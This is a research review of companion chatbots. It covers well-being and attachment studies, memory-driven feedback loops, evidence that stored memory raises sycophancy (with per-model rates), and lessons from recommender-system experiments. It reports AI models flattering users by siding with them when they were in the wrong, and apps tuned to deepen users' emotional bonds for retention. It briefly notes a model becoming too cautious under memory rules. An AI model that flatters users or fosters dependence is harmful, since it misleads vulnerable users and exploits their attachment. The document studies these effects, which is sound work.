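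The researchers simulated what people's chatbot use might have been between the two surveys. The link between chatbot use and lower well-being kept its direction, but weakened as the simulated use moved closer to what people had reported a year earlier. This pattern could arise if chatbot use has a lasting effect on well-being that gradually fades, or if people turn to chatbots when they already feel low.

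Chatbot use at the start of the study had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, once the statistical model accounted for earlier well-being and current use. Earlier well-being was by far the best predictor (0.75). The large gap in the 2025 survey may therefore exist mostly because unhappier people choose to use chatbots for companionship. Chatbot use could also have harmed participants before the study began, since many were already long-standing users.

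### Why other studies find benefits

Short experiments, such as the work on loneliness by De Freitas's team, have found more favourable results. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of student chatbot users by Bethanie Maples and co-authors as evidence of benefit. Nguyen and colleagues note that some users credit companions with easing their loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Users' own accounts are weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody can know how those users would have felt without the app.

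Zhang and colleagues list a 2026 study by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn among those that link companion use to worse outcomes. Folk and Dunn examined whether turning to AI for companionship predicts loneliness, and vice versa.

The two sets of results need not conflict. Suppose companion users score 6 out of 10 for loneliness but would score 7 without the chatbots, and other people score 4. An experiment would correctly show that companions reduce loneliness by a point, and a survey would also be correct in showing that users are lonelier than other people. Much of the disagreement could arise because experiments and surveys compare different groups.

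The time span also matters, because chatting can relieve loneliness for an evening but replace time with friends over a year. The outcomes differ as well, since loneliness after a conversation is only a small part of a well-being score that includes life satisfaction and belonging. Finally, a survey of established users misses anyone who left, whether they felt better after two weeks or felt worse.

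These differences could explain the disagreement, but nobody yet knows how much each contributes. Finding out would require randomly assigning people to use a companion chatbot or not, then following them for a long time and measuring the same outcomes throughout.

### Attachment to a new chatbot

Hwang and colleagues address more directly whether apps create attachment or attract people who attach easily. They first surveyed 303 Replika and Character.AI users, then asked some of them to chat once a week with a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. The chatbot had no invented personality and only brief instructions to listen and respond. In the first week 110 people took part, and 84 completed the fourth.

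How people saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new one. This suggests that users bring some of their attachment from one chatbot to the next, so an app could have many attached users without having caused their attachment. Repeated contact also seems to matter, because people's views of the new chatbot moved closer to their views of their own companion from the third week. But if the 26 people who dropped out were the ones who found the new chatbot least like their own, the gap would have narrowed without anyone changing their mind.

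Hwang and colleagues surveyed people about their own companions only once, so the study doesn't show how their attachment developed. The researchers propose a sequence in which users see a chatbot as capable of acting for itself, begin to feel a social bond, engage and confide more, and finally become attached or dependent. They tested 840 versions of this sequence and found support for all except those that included one measure of self-disclosure. Since almost every attitude predicted every other, a simpler explanation is that enthusiastic users give high answers to most questions. About half of the supported paths lost statistical significance when the researchers swapped the two middle steps. This favours the proposed order, but establishing it would require measurements at different times.

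In the survey, "engagement" was among the most consistent predictors of dependence. The survey measured engagement by asking people how involved they felt in a mutual exchange, not by counting messages or days of use, so the result doesn't show that people who send more messages become more dependent.

This study and the transcript study are not independent evidence either, because Nguyen and colleagues analysed chats donated by people from the same group of 303.

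### How common dependence might be

None of these samples can support an estimate of how many users are dependent. The studies recruited current or recent users who volunteered, often for pay, and selected them for established or heavy use. Dependence is probably more common in such a group than among users overall.

Surveys of the general public have better samples but measure use rather than dependence. According to figures cited by Nguyen and colleagues, 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 12% use them for emotional support or advice. Zhang and colleagues cite another survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. These figures evidently depend heavily on how a companion is defined and whether people who tried one only once are included.

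To estimate dependence soundly, researchers would need to follow a random sample of new users, including those who quit. They would ask users whether they had tried to cut down and what they had given up for the chatbot, then compare the answers with usage records. Outside researchers would find it hard to draw such a sample, but the companies already have a list of everyone who signs up.

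## Memory and personalisation

A companion chatbot can adapt to one person without further training. Its parameters stay fixed, but the app keeps notes on the user and adds some of them to the model's input. Because these notes come from earlier conversations and influence later ones, each user can have their own small feedback loop. This loop can update after each message or session, while the loop through training updates only with a new model version.

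### How an app remembers

A typical memory system repeats five steps:

1. A language model picks out facts from the chat that seem worth keeping, such as the name of the user's cat.
2. The app saves them in a store for that user.
3. When the user writes again, the app searches the store for relevant notes.
4. It places those notes in the prompt, next to the character's description and the recent conversation.
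5. The model responds, and the app updates the store.

In symbols, with xₜ for the user's message, mₜ for the memory, yₜ for the response and θ for the model's parameters:

yₜ ~ P(y | xₜ, mₜ; θ)

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

In the first line, the model draws its response at random, with probabilities that depend on the message and the memory. In the second, an update rule U combines the old memory with the latest exchange. θ has no time subscript because nobody is retraining the model. The update includes the response yₜ, so the app may store an idea that the chatbot introduced. The user's next message is also partly an answer to yₜ, so the chatbot's response affects its next input.

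*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example, a voice agent called InteLLA. It searches past conversations at every turn and stores a summary after each session. It also opens each new session with a remark based on the previous one, so it chooses the first topic.

### One remark over five sessions

Suppose an app keeps ten notes on a user, Dana, and replaces them with ten new ones after every session. In the first session she mentions once that her flat has felt lonely since she moved, and one note records this. The app treats emotional notes as important, so it is three times as likely to retrieve this note as any other. If the conversation reflects the retrieved notes and the new notes reflect the conversation, the odds that a note concerns loneliness triple each session.

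| Session | What happens | Average share of notes about loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana mentions her flat once during a sea story | 10% |
| 2 | The captain asks whether the flat still feels lonely, and she answers | 25% |
| 3 | He leaves the wheel in a storm to comfort her | 50% |
| 4 | She starts with her bad day, since he will ask anyway | 75% |
| 5 | The ship hardly comes up | 90% |

If the app retrieved every note with equal probability, the share would stay at 10% on average, though it could still drift by chance. So memory doesn't have to narrow a conversation, but it does when something favours the same topic every time, such as the app's ranking or Dana's habit of giving longer answers to sympathetic questions.

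Anyone who read only the transcript of session 5 would probably conclude that Dana had come for comfort, though she may be no lonelier than she was in session 1.

A chatbot's memory can be a nuisance even when it is accurate. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed eight users of companion apps and other chatbots about memory. One said that a character had abandoned a life-or-death scene to soothe a fear of thunder it had remembered. Another was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days before. A third complained of being treated as introverted in every situation. Eight interviews can't show how common these problems are.

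### Memory in Replika, Character.AI and Talkie

Replika's app has a Memory tab that lists facts about the user, their pets and the people in their life. Users can read or remove each one, according to Replika's *Profile Information*, and can add their own. A second layer of memory draws on patterns in the whole conversation history, but the tab doesn't show it, so users can't inspect it. Replika tells users that upvoting a correct recollection reinforces it, and advises them to delete memories only when necessary.

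Character.AI at first reserved its pinned and automatic memories for subscribers. In May 2025 it gave all users a box for key facts about themselves or a character (Wang, 2025, *Character.AI Enhances User Experience with Chat Memories Feature*). It added a larger set of tools in May 2026 (Kim, 2026, *Character.AI Expands Memory Tools Amid Legal Scrutiny*). Story Memory lets users pin messages so that they carry over into future chats, and subscribers get twice as many pins as other users. A feature called Facts automatically records characters' quirks, relationships and histories, which users can edit. A display shows what is filling the memory.

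For Talkie, MiniMax says that its M2-her model picks up a user's style and long-term habits without instructions, but it doesn't describe a particular memory feature. It also tests whether models keep track of the relationships between characters that users have invented. Its reasons are commercial as well as artistic. Conversations drop off sharply after 20 turns, and MiniMax concluded that long-term retention depends on a stable emotional connection, so it aims to "continuously deepen emotional bonds".

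Memory could also raise retention without making conversations any better. If Dana moves to a rival app, she has to start again with a captain who knows nothing about her.

Users don't just supply facts. They also shape the character, often without opening a memory menu:

- **Regenerating** typically removes the rejected response from the conversation. The model continues from the version the user kept, and tends to match its style.
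- **Editing** puts the user's words in the character's mouth. The model then treats them as something the character really said.
- **Pinning** keeps a passage available long after the conversation around it has grown too long for the prompt.

Suppose that one in five of the captain's farewells is possessive. If Dana regenerates until she gets one, she will need five attempts on average. If she then pins it, the captain will have an example to follow in later chats. Dana initially chose this possessiveness for one dramatic scene, but the captain may now object whenever she wants to go to bed.

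### How stored context changes answers

The best evidence that memory changes a model's behaviour comes from general assistants. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park et al., 2025) studied 38 American students who used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

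Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, or with a short memory profile that a language model extracted from that history. The last two columns give the change from the no-context condition in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | With the full history | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
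| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Adding a memory profile raised the share of cases in which Gemini sided with the user from under a third to about three-quarters. The short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from, possibly because only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the response. The experiment can't separate the effect of the facts in the profile from that of the instruction. In three models, unrelated conversations that ChatGPT had generated also raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points, so some of the effect doesn't depend on information about the user.

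These models date from 2025, and the researchers could not test the memory features of commercial apps. A language model did the scoring and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that developers can avoid the problem. Companion apps may not have done so, because users may want a companion that takes their side.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found that persistent memory can amplify sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026) identifies three kinds of stored note that encourage it: the user's strong beliefs, self-image and claims to expertise. Its questions are objective and never ask for the user's point of view, so any slant in the answers must come from the notes. Both papers use test cases designed to provoke sycophancy, so they can't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

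Sycophancy can also affect what an app stores in memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) uses the term "persistent sycophancy" for cases where an assistant accepts a user's claim, saves it as a note, and relies on that note in a later chat that doesn't include the original conversation. Suppose Dana has a row with her sister and tells the captain that her sister has never cared about her. He agrees, and the app stores the claim as a fact. When Dana asks a month later whether to go to her sister's wedding, the prompt includes the note but no longer mentions the row. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether a model correctly ignores, limits or updates memories, as well as whether it correctly uses them.

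### Better recall, stronger attachment or a changed user

If Dana's conversations change after an app introduces memory, there are three possible reasons. The app may recall more, she may have become more attached to the captain, or she may have changed in a way that would show even if she used a different chatbot or none at all.

One way to find out would be to give her a new captain with an empty memory store. If she goes straight back to sea stories, the stored notes were probably steering the conversation. If she starts with her bad day, she has formed a new habit. If she asks for the old captain back, that suggests attachment.

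Nobody has run quite this test, but the InteLLA study comes close to the question. Its 24 students talked to the agent for about five minutes a day over ten sessions and rated each one on seven-point scales. When a student rated the agent's memory one point higher, their comfort with disclosing personal matters was 0.165 points higher in the next session. In the other direction, an extra point of comfort predicted 0.268 points more perceived memory, although this link was not significant in a stricter analysis. Multiplying the two gives the strength of the full circle:

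0.165 × 0.268 ≈ 0.04

An extra point of perceived memory would come back as 0.04 points two sessions later. On its own, a loop that weak fades out.

Perceived memory also differs from recall. One of the two questions used to measure it asked whether the agent understood the student, and students who had enjoyed the previous session gave higher ratings. The memory store grew after every session, but average perceived memory didn't rise over the ten sessions. Sumida and colleagues gave every student the version with memory, so the study can't show what would have happened without it.

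*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) describes an experiment comparing a chatbot presented as "Familiar" with one presented as a "Stranger". The results suggest that closeness doesn't depend on a shared past. People who talked to the familiar chatbot preferred it to ask factual questions before emotional ones, while one person who talked to the stranger described "a strong sense of friendship". Hwang and colleagues also found, with their generic chatbot, that some attachment comes from the users themselves.

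There is even less evidence that a companion's memory affects users' lives outside the app. A 21-day trial with 183 participants, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found that daily chats with a companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health. But the trial compared the companion with word games rather than with a companion without memory, so it did not isolate the effect of memory.

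### The case for memory

Forgetting can also discourage users from building a relationship with a chatbot. One of the InteLLA students stopped trying after the agent forgot her cat's name, and from then on used it for speaking practice. Guo and colleagues' interviewees felt more immersed when a character remembered things unprompted, and especially liked it when the character didn't announce that it had remembered. One was pleased to be asked whether her latest batch of jasmine had dried yet. Another liked it when a character silently put her hand in his pocket, as he had done before.

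A visible store also gives users some control they don't have over a model's parameters. Dana can delete the note about her flat, which she could not do if the app had learned about it through training. Several interviewees wanted to inspect, correct or delete what the app had kept, and one wanted it to ask before using anything. This control is of little use to people who don't know what is stored. *AI Never Forgets*, a study of ChatGPT users, found that most were unpleasantly surprised to see what ChatGPT had remembered about them.

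Memory could also help a chatbot notice distress. If the app remembered Dana's previous evenings, it could in principle recognise that she has had ten bad ones in a row and encourage her to call a friend. It would need the same note that took over her sea stories, so a ban on storing emotional facts would remove this benefit along with the problem.

An expiry date on a note about Dana's loneliness makes no difference if the captain asks about it in every session, because each answer produces a new note. This would also be true of a one-week expiry, which one interviewee thought was long enough to remember a passing mood.

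Guo and colleagues instead wrote a prompt that makes the model check each memory before using it. The checks cover whether the memory is still true, whether the user has permitted this use, whether it adds anything, why it belongs in the conversation now, and how much it implies about the user. In 80 invented situations, two language models used as judges chose the resulting responses over those from a short basic prompt, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points.

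The memory rules may account for only part of the improvement. DeepSeek's model improved the most, by margins of 41 and 35 points, but these fell to 10 and 9 when the comparison prompt included the same general advice on conversation and lacked only the memory rules. The checks can also make a model too cautious. When a user was losing sleep over "that thing", one model refused to guess what it was, even though it had two likely candidates. No human users have rated the responses.

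### From one user's memory to the shared model

Dana's loop affects only Dana until a company trains on her conversations. Meta, for example, trains on chats with recent versions of its characters. In the training data, a chat that memory has steered towards loneliness looks like any other chat about loneliness.

Under a label such as Chai's, the captain's question about the user's flat counts as a success because she answers it. If the training example includes the stored note, the next model learns to raise loneliness with people whose notes mention it. If the note is missing, the captain appears to have asked about loneliness unprompted and received a reply, so the next model may ask people who have never brought it up. Their answers will then go into their own stored notes.

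An app that ranks emotional notes highly does so for every user. One user's loop among millions has little effect on the training data, but the loops would all push it in the same direction.

Replika says that its memory works "locally within your experience", but the company has also used users' votes to fine-tune its shared model. If a user upvotes the chatbot for remembering that they are lonely, the vote could both strengthen that memory and teach the model to mention loneliness to other people.

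## Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products to show each user, and many learn from clicks, viewing time and other signs of engagement. Researchers have modeled how this could change what people want, and have run large experiments on social media feeds that measured people's opinions as well as their activity. Chai's and Meta's published tests of companion chatbots measured only activity. The feed experiments show that algorithms change what people see and how much they use a platform. Evidence that the algorithms change people's opinions is weaker, and most of it comes from X.

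### How a taste can amplify itself

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in an item, or a category of items, by a number μ. It is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. When the system shows the item, the chance of a click is

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

A click then raises μ by a fixed amount δ, and ignoring the item lowers μ by δ.

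Suppose Dana is neutral about romance stories (μ = 0) and δ is 0.5. If she clicks on the first one, μ increases to 0.5 and her chance of clicking on the next one rises from 50% to 62%. A second click raises the chance to 73%, and a third to 82%. If she had ignored the first three, the chance would have fallen to 18%.

The average change in her taste per story is δ(2P − 1), which is zero when she is neutral, +0.23 when μ = 1 and +0.38 when μ = 2. The stronger her taste, the faster it tends to grow. Jiang and colleagues call this runaway process degeneracy, and prove that under conditions like these it continues for as long as the system keeps showing the item. The model has only one user, so all of the change is within-user.

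A user's interests can become more and more extreme even if the system picks items at random, because her own reactions to the items drive the change. The recommender affects how fast this happens. In a simulation with 100 items, five of which were shown at each of 5,000 steps, random recommendations caused the slowest drift. The other recommenders soon narrowed the user's top interests to the five most self-reinforcing items. A recommender that knew every item's δ and always showed the items with the highest values caused the fastest drift. It also earned the most clicks in the long run, so in this model, maximising engagement means changing the user's interests as quickly as possible.

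Whether interest drifts steadily to an extreme depends on the sign of δ. If δ is negative, each click makes the next less likely, as when someone has had enough of a genre, and interest tends to return to zero. About half the simulated items had a negative δ. The rule used by Jiang and colleagues implies a steady drift to an extreme only for the other half, although they write that interest in every item goes to an extreme. The mathematics can't show which real tastes grow with exposure and which fade.

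Engagement and amplification can also conflict. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) report that showing less potentially objectionable content on a large video service raised engagement by up to 2%. Facebook (2021), summarizing their work, says that recommenders can amplify preferences only "for certain user behaviors".

### Estimating a shift in advance

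A company could try to learn from its own logs how its users react. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this before a new recommender reaches anyone:

1. Train a model on past sessions to infer each user's preferences from what the system offered and what the user chose.
2. Let the new recommender make offers to simulated users who behave as the model predicts, and record how their preferences move.
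3. Compare the result with a "safe" path, such as no change at all, or the change that would occur with random recommendations. The random recommender stands in for having no recommender.

The comparison scores the same choices under both the new and the old preferences. An item that is worth 0.9 to a user with the new preferences but would have been worth 0.2 with the old ones adds 0.7 to the distance between the two paths. The company can then add the safe-path values to the training target, so that a recommender gains less by changing its users' preferences.

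Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever was easier to satisfy. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, measured against three sets of preferences.

| Recommender's training target | Users' current preferences | Their initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
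| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement plus both safe-path values | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training for long-term engagement produced 31% more engagement than training for the next choice, but the chosen items had no value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The penalty reduced engagement by 30% and kept users much closer to both safe paths.

Like Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, this experiment can't show that real users shift. The model trained on logs was also too optimistic, estimating the two negative values in the table at 1.28 and 2.05, although it ranked the recommenders in the right order.

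Chai already has a comparison group close to the random baseline. That group talked to a chatbot without a reward model, which amounts to choosing at random among the candidate responses. But users might also become attached to that chatbot, so "safe" would mean only that the reward model did not increase that attachment.

### What algorithms show people

Someone's YouTube history mixes their own choices with YouTube's suggestions. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They used the viewing histories of 125 users, most of them heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each user, four bots watched the first 60 videos from that user's history. One bot then watched the user's next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's suggestions. Of those three, one chose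 the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random sidebar video, and one chose a random homepage video.

On average, the bots that followed the suggestions watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the number of far-right videos in the person's history. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist had watched. Far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

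This is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing these viewers towards more extreme videos after it changed its algorithm in 2019. It is weaker evidence about whether YouTube had changed the viewers themselves before then, because the method treats a person's later viewing as their own preference, though years of recommendations may have shaped it. The method also relies on bots, which have no opinions that recommendations could change.

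In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the top ten tweets in each of 806 users' algorithmic Twitter feeds with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24).

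In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared the platform's algorithmic and chronological feeds in 2023, around the time Twitter became X. Posts by political activists were 27% more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts by news outlets were 58% less common. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common.

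In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The effect of ranking for engagement therefore depends on the platform and on what the ranked content is compared with. YouTube's suggestions, for example, looked moderate compared with what heavy partisans chose for themselves.

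### What people do

Guess and colleagues found that a chronological feed substantially reduced participants' time and activity on Facebook and Instagram. In Twitter's internal tests, people also spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed, according to Milli and colleagues.

Spending more time did not mean that people much preferred what they saw. Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Participants rated the algorithm's selection only slightly higher overall (0.06 standard deviations) and its political tweets lower (−0.18). This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that behaviour can be a poor guide to what people want.

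Ranking tweets by people's answers also has a drawback. When the researchers re-sorted the same tweets this way, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they included fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents.

Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and paid them to stay on it. Among the roughly one quarter who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also increased the share who followed at least one conservative account afterwards, to 11.7% compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

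Those new follows would have continued to affect what people saw even without the algorithm. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who hadn't. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

### What people think

Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political attitudes or polarisation, although the feed had changed what people saw and did. Two related experiments, which reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, also left attitudes unchanged, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

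The X experiment suggests one reason for these results. Turning the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person at the median to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25% of those switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect. If a feed changes people's views mostly early on, and they keep following the accounts it led them to, turning it off later will have little effect even if the feed once influenced them.

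That explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may simply react differently to the algorithm. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but could not rule out unrecorded ones, such as a desire for control.

Neither switch affected party identity, well-being or affective polarisation (the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other). The University of St.Gallen's summary suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues.

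More targeted changes to feeds have shifted affective polarisation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a browser extension to reorder political posts on X as people scrolled. Moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up increased polarisation, and moving them down reduced it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking methods on 9,386 social media users in 2024 and reports that they can reduce polarisation without sacrificing engagement.

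These experiments show that feeds can change attitudes, but not that optimising for engagement normally does so, because the researchers chose what to promote. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) addresses engagement more directly, through a controlled experiment. Combining personalisation with a reward for engagement increased consumption of ideologically extreme content and divided the audience further.

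An immediate reaction may also fade. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents after reading tweets the algorithm selected, but they answered the survey questions right after each tweet.

### From feeds to companion chatbots

A recommender can offer only what somebody has already made, whereas a chatbot writes something new for each user. If Dana likes possessive sea captains, a video site may run out of them, but a chatbot can keep writing new ones. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a steady supply of new items stopped some recommenders from driving interests to extremes. New chatbot text may not have this protective effect, because an item in the model can be a whole category, and a thousand different jealous scenes still belong to one category. Chatbots' ability to keep supplying what a user likes therefore suggests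 larger effects than recommenders have, at least where training has changed what the chatbots write. Chai's best-of-four method was closer to an ordinary recommender with four items to choose from.

Heavy use also suggests that companion chatbots could have larger effects. Gauthier and colleagues expect the feed to affect occasional users less because they see less of it, and Character.AI's users spent an average of about two hours a day on the service. New users may be especially easy to influence. The opinions that moved on X were the less settled ones, and a person's attachment to a new character starts from almost nothing, while their party identity may be decades old.

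On the other hand, a feed can adapt its ranking to each person far more closely than a companion company can adapt its training. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm chose which tweets to show each user by predicting ten kinds of engagement. A companion platform typically trains one model for everybody, which suggests that its training has smaller effects than a feed's ranking, although memory can still personalise a chat. Users can also edit or regenerate a chatbot's responses, so their own preferences may matter even more than they did on YouTube.

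The effect of privacy is harder to predict. Nobody else sees Dana's conversations, so no friend can tell her that the captain is too possessive. But private chat lacks the crowd that rewards outrage on social media. Much of the effect of feed algorithms may come from encouraging people to post more of whatever spreads, which experiments on individual users' feeds can't measure. One-to-one chat largely removes that incentive.

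It is also unclear what difference a chatbot's replies make. The captain can respond to Dana's doubts as soon as she expresses them, which a video can't do. But if he mostly follows her lead, the conversation may reflect her existing tastes more than it changes them.

These feed experiments did not measure attachment, the outcome that matters most for companion apps. The closest outcome they measured was well-being, and the seven-week X experiment found no significant effect on it. Many companion users stay for more than a year. Over that time, small changes might build up (a positive δ in Jiang and colleagues' model), or people might get bored (a negative δ).

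The one-sided result on X suggests that a company could move long-standing users of a companion app to a chatbot trained without engagement labels and see no change, even if the old chatbot had affected them. Its influence could persist in their habits, their attachment and the app's stored notes, much as the followed accounts persisted on X. A test on new users, like Chai's 30-day tests, avoids most of this problem.

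### Feeds that recommend characters

A companion app that suggests characters to chat with is a recommender system, because it chooses among existing items and learns from what users select. Jiang and colleagues' model applies directly, with types of character as the items. If a user opens a chat with a jealous captain, the app may suggest more jealous captains, and the user's interest in them could grow or fade with each one.

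On platforms where users create the characters, the recommendation feed can also affect which characters they create. If jealous captain characters get the most chats, creators have a reason to write more of them, so even someone who ignores the recommendations will find more of them in a search.

Researchers could adapt the YouTube method to such a feed. Bots would first open the same characters as a real user. One would then continue with that user's choices, while another would take the top suggestion each time. Comparing them would show whether the feed leads people towards more romantic or possessive characters than they would choose themselves. Chai and Meta's published experiments can't be used to test this because they compare chatbots rather than ways of ranking characters.

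When a chatbot app's feed promotes a character, that character gets more conversations and so supplies more of the next model's training data, unless the company corrects for popularity, as Meta and MiniMax do.

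## Separating changed users from selected users

People who use chatbots mainly for companionship tend to report lower well-being than other users. This may be because lonely people seek out companion chatbots, because lonely users stay longer than others, or because the chatbots make people lonelier. A survey of current users can't distinguish between these explanations. For example, each history of an invented app below ends with 1,000 users, 400 of whom are very lonely, in a country where 20% of people are very lonely.

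| History | People who sign up | Very lonely at sign-up | What happens over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely people seek out the app | 1,000 | 400 | Everyone stays, and nobody changes |
| Lonely users stay longer | 4,000 | 800 | 400 of the lonely users stay, but only 600 of the other 3,200 |
| The app makes people lonelier | 1,000 | 200 | Everyone stays, and 200 more become very lonely |

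Attachment poses the same problem, since people can bring it to an app or develop it there. A real app probably has users of each kind. Even if nobody's loneliness changes, the chatbot could still affect which users stay, because a different chatbot might have kept more of the 2,600 less lonely people who left.

### Splitting a change into two parts

A company with dated logs can go further than a survey. It can divide its users into groups and work out how much of a change in the data comes from the groups' sizes and how much from their behaviour. Let s be a group's share of all messages, and r the share of that group's messages that are romantic. The overall romantic share is the sum of s × r over the groups. Between two dates, it changes by

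Σ (change in s) × (average r) + Σ (average s) × (change in r)

where each average is taken over the two dates. The sum on the left is the part due to composition, and the sum on the right is the part due to behaviour within the groups.

Suppose heavy users' share of messages rises from 60% to 80%, and the romantic share of their messages rises from 50% to 55%. The romantic share of light users' messages stays at 10%.

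| Group | Share of messages | Romantic share | Composition (points) | Behaviour (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 60% → 80% | 50% → 55% | 0.20 × 52.5 = +10.5 | 0.70 × 5 = +3.5 |
| Light users | 40% → 20% | 10% → 10% | −0.20 × 10 = −2.0 | 0.30 × 0 = 0 |
| Everyone | 100% | 34% → 46% | +8.5 | +3.5 |

Of the 12-point rise, 8.5 points come from composition and 3.5 from behaviour. Using starting values instead of the averages would give 8 and 3, with one point left over because the group that grew also changed. The averages split that point evenly between the two.

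The 3.5 points may still not be within-user change. For example, half of the heavy users' messages might come from romance fans, who write romantic messages 90% of the time, and half from adventurers, who do so 10% of the time. If the fans' share of these messages grows to 56.25%, the heavy users' average rises from 50% to 55%, although no user's rate of romantic messages has changed. The formula can also count within-user change as composition. This happens when a user becomes attached to a character and writes twice as much, which raises the heavy users' share of all messages.

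Treating every user as a group of one avoids the problem of hidden subgroups, but it works only for people who were active on both dates. Even for them, the formula doesn't show why their behavior changed. A user may write more romantic messages because of a divorce, or because the chatbot now starts the flirting.

### Correcting for who joins and who answers

When researchers can't assign people at random, they can look for comparison users who resemble the companion users. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Reddit posts in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. They identified Replika users by searching for phrases such as "my Replika" and collected each person's posts for a year before and after their first appearance in a Replika forum.

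A statistical model then estimated how likely each person was to belong to the Replika group, based on their earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress. The researchers compared people with similar estimates. This left 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups of 5,657 to 6,770 people each. One group had posted in forums about general chatbots, one in forums about voice assistants, and one in forums about neither.

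They also used a method called difference-in-differences:

Effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison users after − before)

This removes any stable difference between the groups. If Replika users always write gloomier posts, that difference cancels out. It also removes any trend that affects both groups equally.

Expressions of loneliness were 63–106% more common among Replika users, and expressions of suicidal thoughts were 28–52% more common, depending on the comparison group. The difference-in-differences estimates for both were positive against all three groups. Replika users also wrote more about other people and their relationships.

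These results are weaker evidence of harm than they look, mainly because the study dates the start of companion use from a person's first post in a Replika forum, and they may have used the app for months by then. The collected posts also seem to include those in the Replika forums, where people discuss loneliness and relationships. By definition, nobody had posted there before their start date, so a new topic of conversation could be mistaken for a change in mood.

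Much of the estimated rise in loneliness also seems to come from a fall in the comparison groups. Yuan and colleagues put the change in lonely language at 0.03 for Replika users and between −0.30 and −0.47 for the comparison groups. If these are proportional changes, as they appear to be, lonely language hardly rose among Replika users and fell sharply among the others. Matching can produce such a fall. If Replika users were lonelier to begin with, the people matched to them will include many who were having an unusually bad year, and most of those people will feel better the next year whatever they do.

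The method also can't remove a difference that arises just as someone joins. The researchers interviewed 18 companion users, one of whom had lost a partner and chose a celebrity character who resembled that partner. If someone like this joined a Replika forum, the death might lead them to write more about grief afterward. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out such life events.

Surveys have a selection problem of their own when people don't answer the second questionnaire. In their year-long survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by using a Heckman selection model, which estimates two things together: who answers, and what they would say. For those who do answer,

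Expected outcome = Xβ + ρσ · λ(Wγ), where λ(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z)

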